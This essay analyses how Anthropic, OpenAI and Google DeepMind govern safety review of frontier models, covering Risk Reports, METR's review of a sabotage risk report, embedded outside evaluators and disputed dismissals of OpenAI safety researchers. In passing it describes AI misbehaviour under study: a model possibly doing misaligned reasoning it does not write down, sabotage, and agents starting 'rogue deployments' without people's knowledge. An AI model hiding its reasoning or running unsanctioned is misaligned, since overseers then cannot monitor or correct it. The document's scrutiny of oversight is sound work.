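Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves models under it and receives reports of breaches. This is an awkward combination of duties, which a bank would divide among at least two of its lines of defense. Anthropic has added some protections, such as letting staff report breaches anonymously. Staff can also go to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including unfounded ones. At least 200 employees must also receive the unredacted Risk Report. Until July 2026 it went to all staff with ordinary clearance, but Anthropic narrowed the group because of the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the contents.

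About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. The check might reveal that a report came out late, but not that a rating was too low.

At Anthropic, outside review of a Risk Report's substance is compulsory only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the automated-research threshold. Management does not fully control when this applies, because the board and the Trust can each declare a report too heavily redacted even if the chief executive disagrees. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review of any Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board, after management has approved it, and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism will usually come too late to affect the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it may later require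 the review to be complete before the board and the Trust consider the report.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and its safeguards. In April 2025, a company spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*) that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under this group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. The company wanted to balance experience with fresh perspectives. But a chair who will soon need another job in the company has a reason not to make enemies.

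Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group only makes recommendations. The company's leaders can reject them and make the final decision on releases. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand information, and the board can reverse them. This is more formal power than most reviewers have, but directors can only reverse decisions they know about, and May's warning signs had not reached even the leaders who handled the July outage. The safety reviews OpenAI has since added should at least give people more chances to object.

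Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave internal bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, the job of approving its response to a dangerous model. The framework described no role for the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, or for an outside reviewer.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal specialists | Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff |
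| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, who can reject the group's advice | Internal councils |
| What the board does | Learns of the decision, and must approve it if rivals' risks play a major role | Oversees through a committee, and can reverse decisions | No role described |
| Outside review | Compulsory in set cases or if the Trust asks | At the company's discretion | At the company's discretion |

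Any board can in principle overrule its executives, but its ability to do so in practice depends on whether directors hear of a decision early enough, and from someone other than the people who made it. All three companies rely mainly on management to inform the board, a weakness that internal audit is meant to fix.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic tried a fuller kind of review before it was required to. Anthropic (2025) rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as very low but not negligible in its trial report, published in October 2025. Anthropic's policy didn't require the report, so no decision depended on it. METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the report. Both could read the passages removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked both whether the removals were justified.

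For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the full report, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and a draft of the internal team's review. It gave Anthropic an assurance checklist of the assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on and asked the company to confirm them. METR followed up in writing and in interviews with staff, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it.

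Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's review. An early version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, mainly because Anthropic had dealt with the others. METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the hidden evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than earlier models, and the company added some details. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Opus 4 might do more misaligned reasoning than it wrote down. This was METR's main disagreement with the report, and it slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion.

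According to Bowman, the internal team also disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Anthropic said its authors largely agreed with both reviews and that more time might have settled some of the remaining disagreements.

A checklist is useful because a company then has to lie to hide a problem, but it does not help with problems the company hasn't noticed. For example, the biological filters were missing from the contractor platforms throughout the pilot. That was outside the subject of the report, but if METR had asked whether the filters ran everywhere, Anthropic could honestly have said yes.

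METR's review came out five months after Opus 4 went on sale. Later reviews have also been slow. METR's reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report came out 67 and 83 days after the report, and Anthropic can publish a new report after three months.

METR has sometimes disagreed with Anthropic, and it criticised the sections on automated research in both of the company's 2026 Risk Reports. Anthropic could remove evidence from the November assessment of its research pace but could not change the verdict. METR's incentives and competence look good by the old bank standard, but it can influence the company only by embarrassing it afterwards.

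### From one model to a whole company

In 2026, METR also began to assess companies instead of single models. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence by what harmful things the agents could do, whether they would attempt them, and whether the safeguards would let them succeed.

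Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read those models' written reasoning and see non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and could then choose which of its secrets METR published, but had no control over the rest of the public text.

METR plans to repeat the exercise at regular intervals whether or not the companies release anything. This schedule makes sense because most of the incidents of 2026 began in tests or internal systems. Covering four companies in one report also makes it harder for any one of them to claim that criticism would put it at a disadvantage. But a company that dislikes the result can decline to take part next time.

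Even a government body can lose access in this way. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic did not let the UK's AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### Evaluators inside the building

That month, after the Hugging Face breach and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outsiders more access. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document at the White House, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the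 spotlight* (2026) reports that the pledge is voluntary and doesn't specify who pays the evaluators, what they may see or whom they report to.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. It also notes that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports bar them from having a financial interest in the company. A joint business group comes close to such an interest, and it is hard to see why an evaluator working inside Anthropic should meet a lower standard than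 an outside reviewer of its reports.

The arrangement with METR is better. In October, six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted much more control over what reviewers published, so the evaluators seem to have gained something by negotiating.

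Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and METR alone is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic's account of its safeguards against these weapons turned out to be wrong in February. SecureBio's current terms would not meet Anthropic's own policy for compulsory reviews, which lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information.

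Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may well be similar, and Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. But METR is there by invitation, while a bank can't legally send its inspectors away. Under the supervision Wills proposes, developers couldn't send their supervisors away either.

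### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn a great deal from employees, so it matters how companies treat those who talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

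Korbak said OpenAI cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason for the firing, but only orally and without details. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni, who denied passing on company secrets, said OpenAI had complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said the stated reason was opening an executive's email, and that Wang still had access from earlier work because the IT department had not removed it.

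OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It later said that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond the work with an outside evaluator, but it did not publish the details. METR declined to comment.

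Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi thinks that most people outside OpenAI believe the researchers, given the company's record, but accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons for its silence. The two accounts could also both be true, since an employee can break a rule about information while helping an evaluator. Whether the dismissal was fair would then depend on whether the rule was clear and whether anyone could have done the job without breaking it.

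In a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders and board members, the three asked the company to keep its promise about embedded evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, but its rules on outside contact will be a better test of its commitment than that statement. Other staff may already be affected. According to CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

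The letter's recipients included the Safety and Security Committee. Its members could review OpenAI's evidence privately and then state whether it justified the dismissals, which would protect the researchers' privacy and any trade secrets. METR's proposals for embedded evaluators include private interviews with staff, which would also help if employees could be confident that they wouldn't lose their jobs for taking part.

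### Independence, access and money

An evaluator who depends on the company for money has a reason to be lenient. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but US law requires listed companies to have an audit. A committee of the board hires the accountants, so the executives whose figures they check cannot simply replace them. Anthropic's Trust plays a similar part when it approves reviewers of the Risk Reports. Embedded evaluators, whom the companies choose themselves, have no equivalent protection.

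Bowman described METR as having no financial relationship with Anthropic, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a subtler one remains because much of METR's influence depends on developers giving it access. Its critical reviews of Anthropic suggest that this dependence has not made it timid so far. Most other evaluators are small non-profits, and few could raise as much money.

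Each outsider who holds a company's secrets gives thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its systems. METR believes that neither exposed sensitive information. Developers therefore have reason to limit what evaluators take away. But letting evaluators work on company computers inside the building avoids much of this risk, so security is a poor reason to limit what they look at.

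Evaluators need a lot of expertise, which is scarce. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the specific settings where they were obtained. Even an evaluator with full access and secure funding would have that problem. The people best able to solve it mostly work for the developers or used to, so strict rules against past ties to developers would exclude many of the most competent reviewers. A waiting period before former employees review their old team's work, like the one banks use for auditors, seems a reasonable compromise.

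Suppose METR's six employees at Anthropic each read 50 randomly chosen records of agents' work and found nothing seriously wrong. By the 3/*n* rule, with 300 records, the true rate of serious problems would probably be below 1%. But with 30,000 agents running at once, 1% would still be 300 agents. The six would do better to test whether the company's own monitoring covers everything it should, which is a system-level audit of the kind Gomez and colleagues describe. An internal audit department could repeat those tests every week and give the evaluators its results, and the evaluators could check a sample to see whether the auditors were doing their job.
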